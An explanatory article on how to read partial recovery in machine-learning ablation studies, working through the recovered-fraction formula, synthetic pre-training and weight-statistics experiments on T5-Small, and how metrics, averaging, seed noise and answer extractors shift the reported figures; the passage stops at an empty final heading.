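# Partial Recovery in Ablation Studies: What It Shows About the Cause of a Benefit

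## Ablations, substitutes and the fraction of a benefit recovered

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace part of a system and measure how its performance changes, to find out what produces a benefit. In machine learning, the system is usually a trained model or the procedure that trained it, and the part might be a component of the model, a training step or a kind of data. The result is often partial. The altered system scores below the full one but above a system that never had the part, so it recovers only some of the benefit. Such a result does not by itself identify the cause of the benefit, and it can be misread in two opposite ways.

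### The vocabulary

A neural network is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the right ones. Choosing the weights' values before training starts is called *initialization*, and the usual method is to draw them at random.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a small network that recognized handwritten digits. Its first layer had 20 units, each of which combines many weighted inputs into one number. After training, the network classified 94.6 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. The researchers then set all the incoming weights of a single unit to zero, which in this network amounts to deleting the unit, and ran the test again. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they deleted one unit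 and by 1.4 when they deleted another. The units whose deletion lowered accuracy most tended to be those whose weights had moved furthest from their random starting distribution.

Developers usually train large models in at least two stages. In *pre-training*, they train the network on a large, general dataset, such as text from the web. In *fine-tuning*, they continue from the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples of the target task. For fine-tuning, pre-training is an expensive way to choose an initialization. Its benefit is the difference in score between the fine-tuned network and one trained on the same task from random weights.

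The score normally comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. A *seed* is the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually get somewhat different scores, and that spread is the noise in the measurement. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for beginning researchers, warns that even runs with the same seed may give different results, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order.

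### From brain lesions to machine learning

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away", and computing borrowed it from brain surgery. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) describes the experiments of Pierre Flourens, a nineteenth-century French physician who removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. The animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and motor function and judgment without the cerebrum. Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. Paul Broca later examined a patient who understood speech but could say only "tan". At autopsy he found a lesion in the left frontal lobe, and he concluded that language has a particular place in the brain. Both men inferred function from the effects of brain damage, but they reached opposite conclusions,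 partly because Flourens's instruments were too crude to make precise lesions.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the inference behind lesion studies. If behaviour gets worse after damage to a region, researchers assume that the region plays some part in producing that behaviour. Much of the trouble with ablations starts when researchers draw a stronger conclusion than this.

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" to technical systems in the mid-1970s, in a tutorial on speech understanding. According to Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Newell's point was that engineers often do not know what each part of their own system contributes, even though they designed it. Removing parts is a practical way to find out. The term is now used more loosely. Hütten and colleagues note that papers also apply it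 to tuning settings and changing a model's structure, and that researchers often run such experiments to justify a design choice after the fact, with little interest in how the model works inside.

Machine-learning researchers have good reason to run ablations. A new method is generally a bundle, such as a new architecture, a new training objective and some extra data processing, and the headline result compares the whole bundle with an older system. That result alone doesn't show which part produced the gain. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change is responsible for the improvement. They cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published gains credited to new network architectures came from better tuning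 of the training settings. A design hardly modified since 1997 performed best once it was tuned equally carefully.

Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, found that between 2023 and 2025 nearly half of all submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also checked 50 papers for which reviewers had proposed a new ablation. In 41 cases, the authors accepted the proposal and added the experiment.

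### Removing, adding and replacing

Krishnamachari distinguishes three designs. Researchers can remove one part from the full system and see how far the score falls. They can add a part to the *baseline*, the system without the ingredient whose benefit they want to explain, and see how far the score rises. Or they can replace a part with something simpler.

The effect of removing a part depends a good deal on whether the removal happens before or after training. DETR is a model that finds objects in images, using an encoder to process the image and a decoder to pick out the objects. Its designers removed the encoder's blocks before training and lost only 3.9 points of average precision, while reading the predictions off the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. From those figures, Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder's attention layers to be the least sensitive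 of the parts they planned to test. They then zeroed half the weights in one kind of component at a time in a trained DETR model. The encoder's attention was the most sensitive, with a loss of 39 points on a measure of how well the model places its boxes. The two sets of scores use different measures, so 3.9 and 39 aren't directly comparable. But the ranking of the parts changed, presumably because a network can learn to manage without a missing part during training but has no chance to adjust when the part is removed afterwards.

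When parts are added to the baseline, the gain from each part may depend on what is already there (an *interaction*). A part that does nothing for a bare baseline can greatly improve the full system.

Most arguments about partial recovery arise from studies that replace a part. A *substitute* is a replacement that keeps some named properties of the original and destroys others. Researchers use substitutes for two reasons. Many systems stop working when a part is missing, so a crude stand-in is the only way to get a score. A substitute also lets researchers test a property of a part instead of the whole part. Of the 230 published ablations that Abramovich and Chechik collected, 59 per cent modified a part and 41 per cent removed one, though not every modification is a substitute by this definition.

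Even deleting a component from a trained network involves a choice of substitute, because the rest of the network still receives something in place of the component's output. Zero is an obvious choice, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Mean ablation, a popular alternative, uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, which keeps the typical level of the signal but removes the variation between inputs. Another option is to use the component's output on a different input, which keeps the signal realistic but gives it the wrong content. Switching between these methods changes what the substitute preserves, and may therefore change the score.

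### The recovered fraction

To say how much of a benefit a substitute brings back, researchers need three scores: for the full system, for the baseline and for the system with the substitute in place. The *benefit* is the full score minus the baseline score. Then

recovered fraction = (substitute score − baseline score) / (full score − baseline score)

In an invented example, a network pre-trained on ordinary English text and then fine-tuned to answer questions scores 80 on a benchmark. The same network without pre-training scores 50, so the benefit of pre-training is 30 points. Researchers then shuffle the words of the text into random order, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. A fresh network pre-trained on the shuffled text and fine-tuned as before scores 62. The recovered fraction is (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 12/30, or 40 per cent. The *remaining gap* is the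 other 18 points, or 60 per cent of the benefit.

A substitute that performs the same as the baseline recovers 0 per cent of the benefit, and one that matches the full system recovers 100 per cent. The fraction can also fall below zero, if the substitute performs worse than the baseline, or rise above 100 per cent, if it outperforms the full system.

### Four claims about the same number

Suppose the researchers now write that word frequencies "explain 40 per cent of the benefit of pre-training". There are at least four things they could mean:

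1. Word frequencies help in this setting. A network that picks up word frequencies in pre-training does better than one with no pre-training.
2. Word frequencies are a *contributing cause* of the original benefit. If someone changed the word frequencies in the real text, the 30 points would change too, whatever else also matters.
3. Word frequencies are the *sole cause*. They account for all 30 points, and nothing else about the text matters.
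4. Learning word frequencies is the *mechanism*, the process by which pre-training on real text in fact produces its benefit.

These claims are easy to confuse. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a headache that went away after a night's sleep did not go away because of aspirin. Similarly, word frequencies could help a network that has nothing better, yet make no difference to how a network pre-trained on real text gets its 80. Even if they do contribute, they may not be the only cause. And even if we knew they were the only cause, we still wouldn't know the mechanism. They might give the weights a convenient scale for fine-tuning to start from, or the network might learn to give less weight to very common words.

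The three designs do not bear on these claims equally.

| Design | What researchers compare | Claim it addresses directly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a part from the full system | Full score with the score after removal | The part is a contributing cause of the benefit |
| Add a part to the baseline | Baseline score with the score after addition | The part helps in this setting |
| Replace a part by a substitute | Substitute score with both other scores | What the substitute keeps helps in this setting; a gap counts against its being the sole cause |

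Removing a part comes closest to addressing the causal question most people have in mind, because it starts from the system whose benefit needs explaining. But damage of any kind may lower a score, so a drop means little until researchers know how much removing a comparable part would lower it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies this standard to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Five heads passed, meaning that zeroing them had a larger effect than zeroing random heads or heads in the same layer, and the effect held up on data not used to choose them. It was much less certain that these heads served the tested task in particular. A large drop also doesn't show that a part is the sole cause, since the benefit may depend on other parts too, just as a car needs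 both spark plugs and fuel to run.

A substitute gives weaker direct evidence than the recovered fraction suggests. The rise from 50 to 62 is good evidence that something the shuffled text kept is useful to a network that would otherwise start from random weights. The experiment did not test whether word frequencies contributed to the original 80. Testing that would require changing the frequencies in the real text and leaving the rest alone. The 18 missing points are evidence against the claim that word frequencies were the sole cause, provided that the gap exceeds the noise, the substitute carries the property intact, and the substitute does not itself hurt performance.

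All of these designs compare final scores, and different processes can produce the same score, so none of them addresses the mechanism directly. Lipton and Steinhardt, who want to see more ablations, say that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Krishnamachari adds that even a clean result on one benchmark does not show that the part would help on another.

### Two mistaken inferences

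When a substitute with a particular property recovers part of a benefit, the result shows that the property helps in that setting. Concluding that the property also explains why the original ingredient worked requires a further premise, that the original works at least partly by the same route as the substitute. The recovered fraction cannot establish this premise, however high it is.

Someone might also infer from the remaining gap that something else must be a cause. This assumes that the substitute supplied the named property in full and did not affect the score in any other way. If the researchers had taken their word frequencies from a small sample of the text, the frequencies would have been approximate, and that alone might account for some of the missing points. Pre-training on shuffled text might also make a network insensitive to word order, a handicap that the untrained baseline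 never had and that fine-tuning must undo. A reader could draw both this inference and the previous one from a pre-training experiment in which a substitute recovered 39 per cent of the benefit.

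## An experiment that recovered 39 per cent of the benefit of pre-training

Wu, Li and Liang (2022) ran this experiment in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* to find out which properties of pre-training produce its benefit. They replaced ordinary text with something simpler, measured how much of the benefit survived, and then simplified again. In the last step they kept only a single number from pre-training, which still recovered about a fifth of the benefit on average.

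### Pre-training on nonsense

The usual explanation for the benefit is that a network learns about language and the world from its pre-training text and carries this knowledge over to the target task. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tested this explanation by using pre-training text that contained no such knowledge. They made up 5,000 three-letter "words" and wrote documents by picking words at random with equal probability, so the text had no grammar, meaning or informative word frequencies. In pre-training, the network had to perform simple operations on these documents, such as copying the first sentence or the sentence that contained a keyword. On two summarization benchmarks, this gave an average of 95 per cent of the gain from ordinary pre-training. On two others, with much shorter summaries, it gave 37 per cent.

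In one of Krishna and colleagues' pre-training tasks, the network received the first half of a nonsense document and had to produce the second half. The words were random, so the first half held no clue to the second. Yet this pre-training raised the score on a benchmark of basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7, compared with 37.5 for the ordinary pre-trained network. It didn't help at all on news articles. They suggested that much of the benefit of pre-training may be "simply better initialization from an optimization perspective". In other words, pre-training may leave the weights at values from which further training goes well, regardless of what the network has learned about language. Wu, Li and Liang tried to measure how much of the benefit this explains.

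### The network, the baseline and the full system

The experiment used T5-Small, a network with 60 million weights that takes in text and produces text. It is one of the smallest models in the T5 family, which Google researchers introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The baseline was T5-Small with its default random initialization. The full system was the same network after Google had pre-trained it on a huge collection of web pages, mainly by hiding short stretches of text and training the network to fill them in.

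Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six target tasks, although they tested some of the substitutes on only one or two. Two of the six, translating computer code and working out which chemicals react to form a given product, have little to do with ordinary English. They scored summarization by how many words the output shared with a human-written summary, and the other tasks by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

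| Task | Baseline | Full system | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news articles (CNNDM-10K) | 18.9 | 35.8 | 16.9 |
| Turning spoken-style requests into formal commands (MTOP) | 38.6 | 81.0 | 42.4 |
| Turning questions into database queries (WebQSP) | 28.2 | 83.1 | 54.9 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 17.2 | 77.5 | 60.3 |
| Translating Java code into C# | 57.0 | 61.6 | 4.6 |
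| Predicting the starting chemicals of a reaction | 39.2 | 43.1 | 3.9 |

The researchers generated a million examples for each synthetic pre-training task. They usually stopped pre-training at the first checkpoint where the network got more than 99 per cent of the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) right. The tasks that reached that level took between 5,000 and 30,000 training steps, against roughly 524,000 for Google's pre-training. For fine-tuning, the researchers used the learning rate that worked best for the baseline, so this setting, which controls how much each step changes the weights, was not tuned to favour the synthetic tasks.

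For the substitutes that they tested on all six tasks, they calculated the recovered fraction on each task and took the average. The main results, with the MTOP scores alongside, were:

| Starting point for fine-tuning | MTOP score | Average recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on real text | 81.0 | 100% |
| Pre-training on LIME (substituting symbols) | 73.7 | 67% |
| Pre-training on Set (deleting repeated tokens) | 71.7 | 65% |
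| Pre-training on Identity (copying) | 68.6 | 46% |
| Random weights with the statistics of the Set network | 66.6 | 39% |
| Default random weights, with lower layer-norm values before attention | 56.4 | 21% |
| Default random weights | 38.6 | 0% |

### From reasoning exercises to copying

LIME was the best of the existing synthetic tasks. Wu, Rabe and colleagues designed it in *LIME* (2021) to prepare networks for mathematical reasoning, and based it on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Each example has a rule, such as `A*A+B=C`, a case, which lists substitutions (`a` for `A`, `b` for `B`, `d+e` for `C`), and a result, which is what those substitutions produce (`a*a+b=d+e`). The network is given two of these parts and has to write the third. Every example draws its symbols afresh, so memorizing what a particular symbol does doesn't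 help.

LIME contains no English, but it raised the news summarization score to 33.2, close to the 35.8 of the network pre-trained on real text. An adapted version of Krishna and colleagues' nonsense task scored slightly lower, at 32.0, even though its operations came from a study of real summaries. Averaged over all six tasks, that version recovered 47 per cent of the benefit. A third existing task, filling in missing brackets in strings of nested brackets, recovered 49 per cent.

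To test whether the careful design of these tasks mattered, the researchers wrote 18 much simpler ones, such as reversing a sequence, sorting it or counting how often a token occurs, and tried them all on news summarization. Among the best was Set, in which the network deletes repeated tokens and keeps the rest in order, so `a a c b a b` becomes `a c b`. On all six tasks together, Set recovered 65 per cent of the benefit, nearly as much as LIME. Identity, in which the network only copies its input, recovered 46 per cent. It did nearly as well as Set on MTOP but much worse on SQuAD, where it scored 26.1 and Set scored 48.3.

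Wu and colleagues concluded from this that practice in logical operations, a structure resembling that of language, and operations borrowed from real summaries "may not be the necessary factors" behind the benefits of these tasks. If deleting duplicates works about as well as exercises in deduction, a network doesn't need those exercises to get a benefit of that size. The conclusion is suitably modest, because LIME could still help partly through them.

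As a check, the researchers also pre-trained T5-Small on Wikipedia for only 10,000 steps, as many as Set needed, and recovered 77 per cent of the benefit. Set and LIME both recovered less, although LIME took three times as many steps. So the synthetic tasks lacked something that even brief pre-training on ordinary text provides.

### From trained weights to random ones

In the next experiment, the researchers discarded the trained weights and kept only their means and standard deviations. The weights of T5-Small are divided into a little over a hundred blocks, such as the matrix that one attention layer uses to transform its input. For each block in a network pre-trained on a synthetic task, the researchers computed the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. They then filled the same block of a new network with random numbers from a bell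 curve with that mean and standard deviation. If a block contained −1, 2, 2 and 5, for example, they would draw its four new values from a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

A few hundred numbers thus replaced 60 million. The new weights have no particular arrangement, so it is hard to see how they could preserve any skill the network had learned for deleting duplicates. Yet with the statistics of the Set network, fine-tuning still recovered 39 per cent of the benefit of pre-training on real text. That figure is an average across tasks, which ranged from about two-thirds of the benefit on MTOP to slightly below zero on the chemistry task.

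Next, they tested which statistics mattered. The standard deviations were enough for most blocks, since setting the means to zero made almost no difference. The MTOP scores for LIME, Set and Identity were 67.3, 66.5 and 66.3 with only the standard deviations, against 66.1, 66.6 and 67.8 with both statistics. For the layer-norm weights, explained below, they kept the mean instead.

Using a single scale for the whole model mostly did not help. Wu and colleagues gave all the ordinary weights one common standard deviation and all the layer-norm weights one common value. With LIME's values, the network did worse than the baseline on both MTOP and news summarization. Wu and colleagues describe the overall result as "almost no improvements", which is right for four of the six combinations they tried. But Identity's values raised the MTOP score from 38.6 to 59.8, half the benefit of pre-training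 on real text, and Set's raised the summarization score from 18.9 to 26.1. They do not explain these exceptions.

An intermediate version gave each kind of block its own scale but used that same scale in every layer. It kept at least 87 per cent of the gain from the full set of means and standard deviations on these two tasks. So the size of one kind of weight relative to another seems to matter a good deal, and changes in scale from layer to layer seem to matter much less.

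The researchers then transferred the scales of one kind of block at a time and left everything else at its default. Only the scales of the layer-norm weights just before attention helped much. Layer normalization rescales the signals entering a part of the network to a standard size, then multiplies each by a learned weight. In T5 those weights start at 1.0. After pre-training on the synthetic tasks, the average weight before attention had fallen below 0.4 in most layers.

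In the last step, the researchers used no pre-trained network and instead set all the layer-norm weights before attention to one low value by hand. A value of 0.2 raised the summarization score from 18.9 to 28.2, MTOP from 38.6 to 56.4 and SQuAD from 16.0 to 28.2. (The SQuAD baseline is lower here than in the table above because it is an average over five runs.) Across the six tasks, this recovered about 21 per cent of the benefit of pre-training on real text.

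This low setting may help because attention may be easier to train when it starts out spread almost evenly across the text than when it starts with strong random patterns. An attention head multiplies two transformed copies of its input to determine how much one position in a text draws on another. If the input shrinks to a fifth of its usual size, those products shrink to a twenty-fifth, which makes the initial attention almost even. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and no single value was best for every task. SQuAD did best at 0.4, with a score of 36.3, while 0.05 lowered MTOP to 25.7, well below the baseline. No low value helped much on WebQSP, where the best score was 30.6, compared with 63.0 for the full statistics of the Set network.

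### Why the same score can count as 97 per cent or 69

The recovered fraction depends on which network counts as the full system. For the random weights with matching statistics, this could reasonably be either the network pre-trained on real text or the synthetically pre-trained network that supplied the statistics. The second is the natural choice for explaining why synthetic pre-training works.

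On MTOP, the baseline scored 38.6 and the network pre-trained on real text 81.0, so the benefit of real text was 42.4 points. LIME's trained weights scored 73.7, a benefit of 35.1 points, and random weights with LIME's statistics scored 66.1, a gain of 27.5. That gain is 27.5/35.1, or 78 per cent, of the synthetic benefit, but 27.5/42.4, or 65 per cent, of the natural one. The same sums for all three tasks give:

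| Source of the statistics | Trained weights | Random weights with the same statistics | Share of the synthetic benefit | Share of the natural benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 73.7 | 66.1 | 78% | 65% |
| Set | 71.7 | 66.6 | 85% | 66% |
| Identity | 68.6 | 67.8 | 97% | 69% |

The three sets of random weights performed about equally well. Most of the difference between 78 and 97 per cent in the fourth column arises because Identity's trained weights were worse, which left less to recover. The column alone therefore does not show that the statistics matter much more for Identity than for LIME. The 97 per cent is also a share of the benefit of synthetic pre-training, and nearly a third of the benefit of pre-training on real text was still missing. Omitting the word "synthetic" would hide that shortfall.

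The study has been summarized with two different figures. The paper's abstract states that the parameter statistics can attain 39 per cent of the benefits of pre-training. An abstract on Google's research website, under the slightly different title *Insights from Pre-training on Simple Synthetic Tasks* (Li, Liang and Wu, 2022), states that a better scale for initialization can explain 70 per cent. The second figure is consistent with a statement in the full paper that the statistics recover more than 70 per cent of the *synthetic* benefit on MTOP and news summarization. The 39 per cent figure is instead a share of the natural benefit, averaged over six tasks. The difference in tasks matters more, because on MTOP and news summarization the statistics recover between 59 and 69 per cent of even the natural benefit. The other four tasks bring the average for Set down to 39 per cent.

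The verbs differ too. "Attain" describes a score, whereas "explain" implies a cause, for which the experiment gives much less support.

"Pre-trained on real text" can mean more than one thing. Google also trained its original T5 models on labelled examples from the benchmarks during pre-training, including all of the roughly 290,000 in the news summarization dataset. Wu and colleagues considered this unfair and, for summarization, switched to a later version pre-trained only on web text, which scored 35.8. The official T5 model had scored 39.4 in Krishna and colleagues' study. With 39.4 as the full score, LIME's recovered fraction on summarization would be about 70 per cent instead of 85, though the comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently. For SQuAD, Wu and colleagues kept the original T5. SQuAD was one of the benchmarks in Google's study, so its full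 score of 77.5 may partly reflect training on the task itself. If so, the recovered fractions for SQuAD understate how much of the benefit of ordinary text was recovered.

In the published version of the paper, Wu and colleagues warn that the percentages measure performance "along a meaningless linear scale". They say they aimed to show that synthetic pre-training and weight statistics change how a network behaves, not that either is useful in practice.

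### Two remarks about the gap

The statistics recovered 39 per cent of the benefit of real text, and the missing 61 per cent has two parts. Going by the headline averages, about 35 points are the gap between real text and the Set task, and the other 26 or so are the gap between the trained Set network and random weights with its statistics. Wu and colleagues say only that the first gap must come from effects of real text that their synthetic tasks lack, since real text did better even on code and chemistry. Their two remarks about causes concern the second gap and why synthetic pre-training helps.

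They first remark that this gap supports the possibility that something other than better statistics contributes to the benefit. The strength of that support depends on the task. On MTOP, the gap for Identity was less than one point, which is within the noise. The gap was much larger on SQuAD, where the trained Set network averaged 48.2 and random weights with its statistics averaged 31.1, although the second score varied a lot between runs.

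The second remark, by contrast, is that the gap does not rule out better statistics as "the sole cause of benefits", because a different initialization might match more of those statistics. Means and standard deviations don't show, for instance, whether a few weights in a block are far larger than the rest, or whether large weights tend to fall in the same rows. A scheme that also copied such features might recover the full benefit of the trained weights.

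The two remarks are compatible, because each only says that something is possible. The experiment shows that, at least on tasks with a large gap such as SQuAD, random weights with the right mean and standard deviation in each block are not as good a starting point as the trained weights. Learning more would require matching more statistics of the trained weights. Researchers later did this in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. The results varied by task.

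## How scoring, noise and a weak baseline change the fraction

The recovered fraction is calculated entirely from scores, so a different marking rule, a lucky run or a better-tuned baseline can raise or lower it without any change in how the ingredient works. The difference is often a few percentage points, but in one recent case the whole benefit disappeared.

### The scale of the score

Suppose the baseline answers 50 per cent of the questions correctly, the substitute 80 per cent and the full system 95 per cent. The recovered fraction is 30/45, or 67 per cent. Accuracy can also be measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 1 for the baseline, 4 for the substitute and 19 for the full system. The natural logarithms are 0, 1.39 and 2.94, so the recovered fraction is 1.39/2.94, or 47 per cent. The fraction is lower because the step from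 50 to 80 per cent is twice as big as the step from 80 to 95 in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log-odds.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds depends on the reader, and no experiment on the cause of the benefit can settle it. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more questions the system will get right, while a reader who thinks the last few errors are the hardest to remove is better served by log-odds.

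The choice of metric changes the fraction in real results too. Wu and colleagues scored MTOP, the task of turning requests into formal commands, by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit. Random weights with the statistics of the Set network recover 66 per cent of the benefit by exact match and 76 per cent by F1. For LIME, the best of the synthetic tasks, the figures are 83 and 90 per cent.

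A partial recovery stays between 0 and 100 per cent under any change of scale that keeps all the scores in the same order, but it may not if the new measure captures something slightly different. When Wu and colleagues set the layer-norm weights before attention to 0.05, exact match on WebQSP, the database-query task, rose from 25.8 to 30.5, but F1 fell from 71.5 to 71.2. This substitute therefore recovers 8 per cent of the benefit in exact match and none of it in F1.

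### Averaging over tasks

LIME's figure of 67 per cent is the average of six fractions: 85 per cent for news summarization, 83 for MTOP, 86 for WebQSP, 55 for SQuAD, 43 for code translation and 49 for chemistry. If Wu and colleagues had averaged the scores first and then divided, the figure would have been 73 per cent. The mean scores are 33.2 for the baseline, 55.4 for LIME and 63.7 for the network pre-trained on real text, so LIME gains 22.2 points of a possible 30.5.

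The two methods weight the tasks differently. Averaging the fractions gives each task a sixth of the weight. Averaging the scores first weights each task by the size of its benefit in points, so SQuAD, with a benefit of 60.3 points, counts about fifteen times as much as chemistry, with 3.9. Code translation and chemistry together make up a third of the first average and less than 5 per cent of the second. Here are both figures for each starting point:

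| Starting point for fine-tuning | Average of the six fractions | Scores averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Brief pre-training on Wikipedia | 77% | 84% |
| LIME | 67% | 73% |
| Set | 65% | 69% |
| Filling in nested brackets | 49% | 56% |
| Nonsense summaries | 47% | 61% |
| Identity | 46% | 51% |
| Random weights with the statistics of the Set network | 39% | 50% |

Every figure in the right-hand column is higher, because the synthetic tasks and the weight statistics did worst on tasks where there was little benefit to recover. Nested brackets rank slightly above nonsense summaries by the first method but clearly below them by the second. The 39 per cent in the paper's abstract could equally have been 50 with the other method.

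The first method gives a lot of influence to tasks on which pre-training hardly matters. The second adds up points that measure different things, since summarization is scored by shared words and the other tasks by exact matches. Reporting the six fractions separately avoids choosing between the methods, though six numbers are harder to remember than one.

### Dividing by a small benefit

Pre-training on real text improves code translation scores by about 4 points, and rerunning the experiment changes the scores by several tenths of a point. In Wu and colleagues' main table, the baseline scored 57.0, LIME 59.0 and the network pre-trained on real text 61.6, so LIME recovered 2.0/4.6, or 43 per cent, of the benefit. Averaged over five seeds, the three scores were 57.6, 58.3 and 61.2. No score changed by more than 0.7 points, but the recovered fraction fell to 0.7/3.6, or 19 per cent.

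When the benefit is 3.6 points, each extra point for the substitute adds 28 percentage points to the fraction. On MTOP, where the benefit is 42.4 points, it adds only 2.4. This sensitivity to small benefits also affects the averages. If the five-seed scores replace those in the main table, LIME's average of six fractions falls from 67 to 61 per cent, mainly because of code translation and chemistry. Averaging the scores before calculating the fraction gives 73 per cent with either set of scores.

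An interval would warn the reader about this. To calculate one, start with the standard error of each average score, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. Call these errors *s* for the substitute, *f* for the full system and *b* for the baseline, and call the recovered fraction *r*. If the benefit is large compared with its own error, then approximately

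standard error of the fraction = √(s² + r²f² + (1 − r)²b²) / benefit

An error in the baseline score changes the fraction less than an equal error in the substitute's score, because the baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator and its effects partly cancel.

On code translation, the standard deviations over five runs were 1.1 for LIME, 0.7 for the full system and 0.3 for the baseline. The standard errors are therefore 0.49, 0.31 and 0.13, and the standard error of the fraction is 14 percentage points. With only five runs, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.7 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −20 to 60 per cent. This interval includes zero, so the runs don't show whether LIME helps with code translation at all. On MTOP, the baseline varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1, but the interval is only about 80 to 85 per cent because the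 benefit there is so large.

The formula fails when the benefit itself might be zero, because the denominator could then be a tiny number of either sign, and the interval for the fraction has no finite limits. It is better not to report a fraction in that case, since there is no established benefit to divide up.

### Where the marking program looks

Many language models reason in prose before they answer, so a program called an *answer extractor* has to find the answer in the text before marking it. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain can come from the extractor.

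The gain in question comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and code, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers often report that the trained model also does better on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, and take this as a sign that what it learned carries over. But the trained models Lyu studied had also learned to write the final answer in a box, a typesetting convention in mathematics, and some extractors read only boxed answers. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before reinforcement learning and with a boxed B afterwards. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the first one wrong.

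Lyu tested four pairs of models, each a base model with about 7 billion weights and the same model after reinforcement learning. The models answered up to 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. Lyu marked the same outputs twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. The average gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the single extractor, so 82 per cent of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers.

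The measured gain could vary greatly with the extractor. For one pair of models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the gain was 30.6 points with each of two extractors that read only boxed answers, and 1.0 with a third that also accepts letters in the text. A fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8 points. Lyu's own extractor gave a gain of 9.8, which was probably too high because the extractor missed some of the base model's correct answers.

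The training does change the answer format, and that change does cause the higher marks, but this isn't what people mean when they say that practice in mathematics improves performance in other subjects. The same confusion could arise with a substitute. Training that taught a model only to box its answers would presumably recover about four-fifths of the gain when scored with the public extractors and none of it when scored with Lyu's.

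The 82 per cent is a pooled figure from 46 comparisons, each of which covers one pair of models, one test, one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu divided the total gain due to format, 849.2 points, by the total reported gain, 1,032.8 points. Summing before dividing gives larger gains more weight, which stops a comparison with a tiny gain from dominating the result. In one comparison, for example, the gain was 4.4 points with the public extractor, but Lyu's extractor showed a loss of 2.4. The format change therefore accounted for 6.8 points, or 155 per cent of the reported gain. In another, the reported gain was 25.2 points and Lyu's extractor showed a loss of 1.6, a share of 106 per cent. The plain average of the two shares is 130 per cent, but summing first gives 33.6/29.6, or 114 per cent.

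A share above 100 per cent means that the format change hid a loss, or noise that looks like one. Six of the 46 comparisons had such a share. Lyu kept them, reasoning that dropping comparisons because of their share would be selecting on the outcome. Without them, the pooled figure would be 79 per cent.

Summing does not help if the total is close to zero. On a test with free-form answers, the pooled share was 678 per cent under one rule for choosing comparisons, and Lyu did not treat it as a finding. The main result includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, meaning that the lower end of its 95 per cent interval was at least 2 points. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the result from 82 to 75 per cent.

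Lyu's interval for the 82 per cent runs from 77 to 87 and comes from a *bootstrap*. Lyu repeatedly drew a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the share each time. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. It reflects chance in the choice of questions but not in training, because Lyu had only one trained copy of each model. The interval for LIME on code translation reflects differences between training runs but not chance in the choice of questions, because the set of questions was fixed.

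Lyu's extractor might itself favour one kind of model. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, 77 per cent of the reported gain was due to format, compared with 82 per cent by the extractor's. When the extractor found an answer, theirs almost always matched it, but in about a tenth of the responses they found an answer where it had found none. Those extra answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models, which is why the share fell. The sample was too small to show whether the two percentages differ.

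The result did not hold when Lyu tested a larger model, with 32 billion weights, that another group had trained with a different method, DAPO. There the format share was 2 per cent, with an interval from −19 to 20. The base model already boxed 99 per cent of its answers when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model rarely used one when the prompt did not. With so little difference in format, the extractors had little to misread. This pair differs from the others in size, training method and laboratory, so it cannot show which of these matters.

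The share also depends on the prompt. For one of the smaller pairs on one test, it was 88 and 86 per cent with Lyu's two main prompts but 31 per cent with a third. With the third prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45 per cent of its outputs, and most of the improvement came from giving an answer at all, which Lyu's method does not count as format. The share therefore applies only to a particular combination of models, prompt and extractors. Lyu generated all new outputs and did not repeat the developers' own tests, so 82 per cent is not an estimate of how much of their published gains is real.

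### A better baseline

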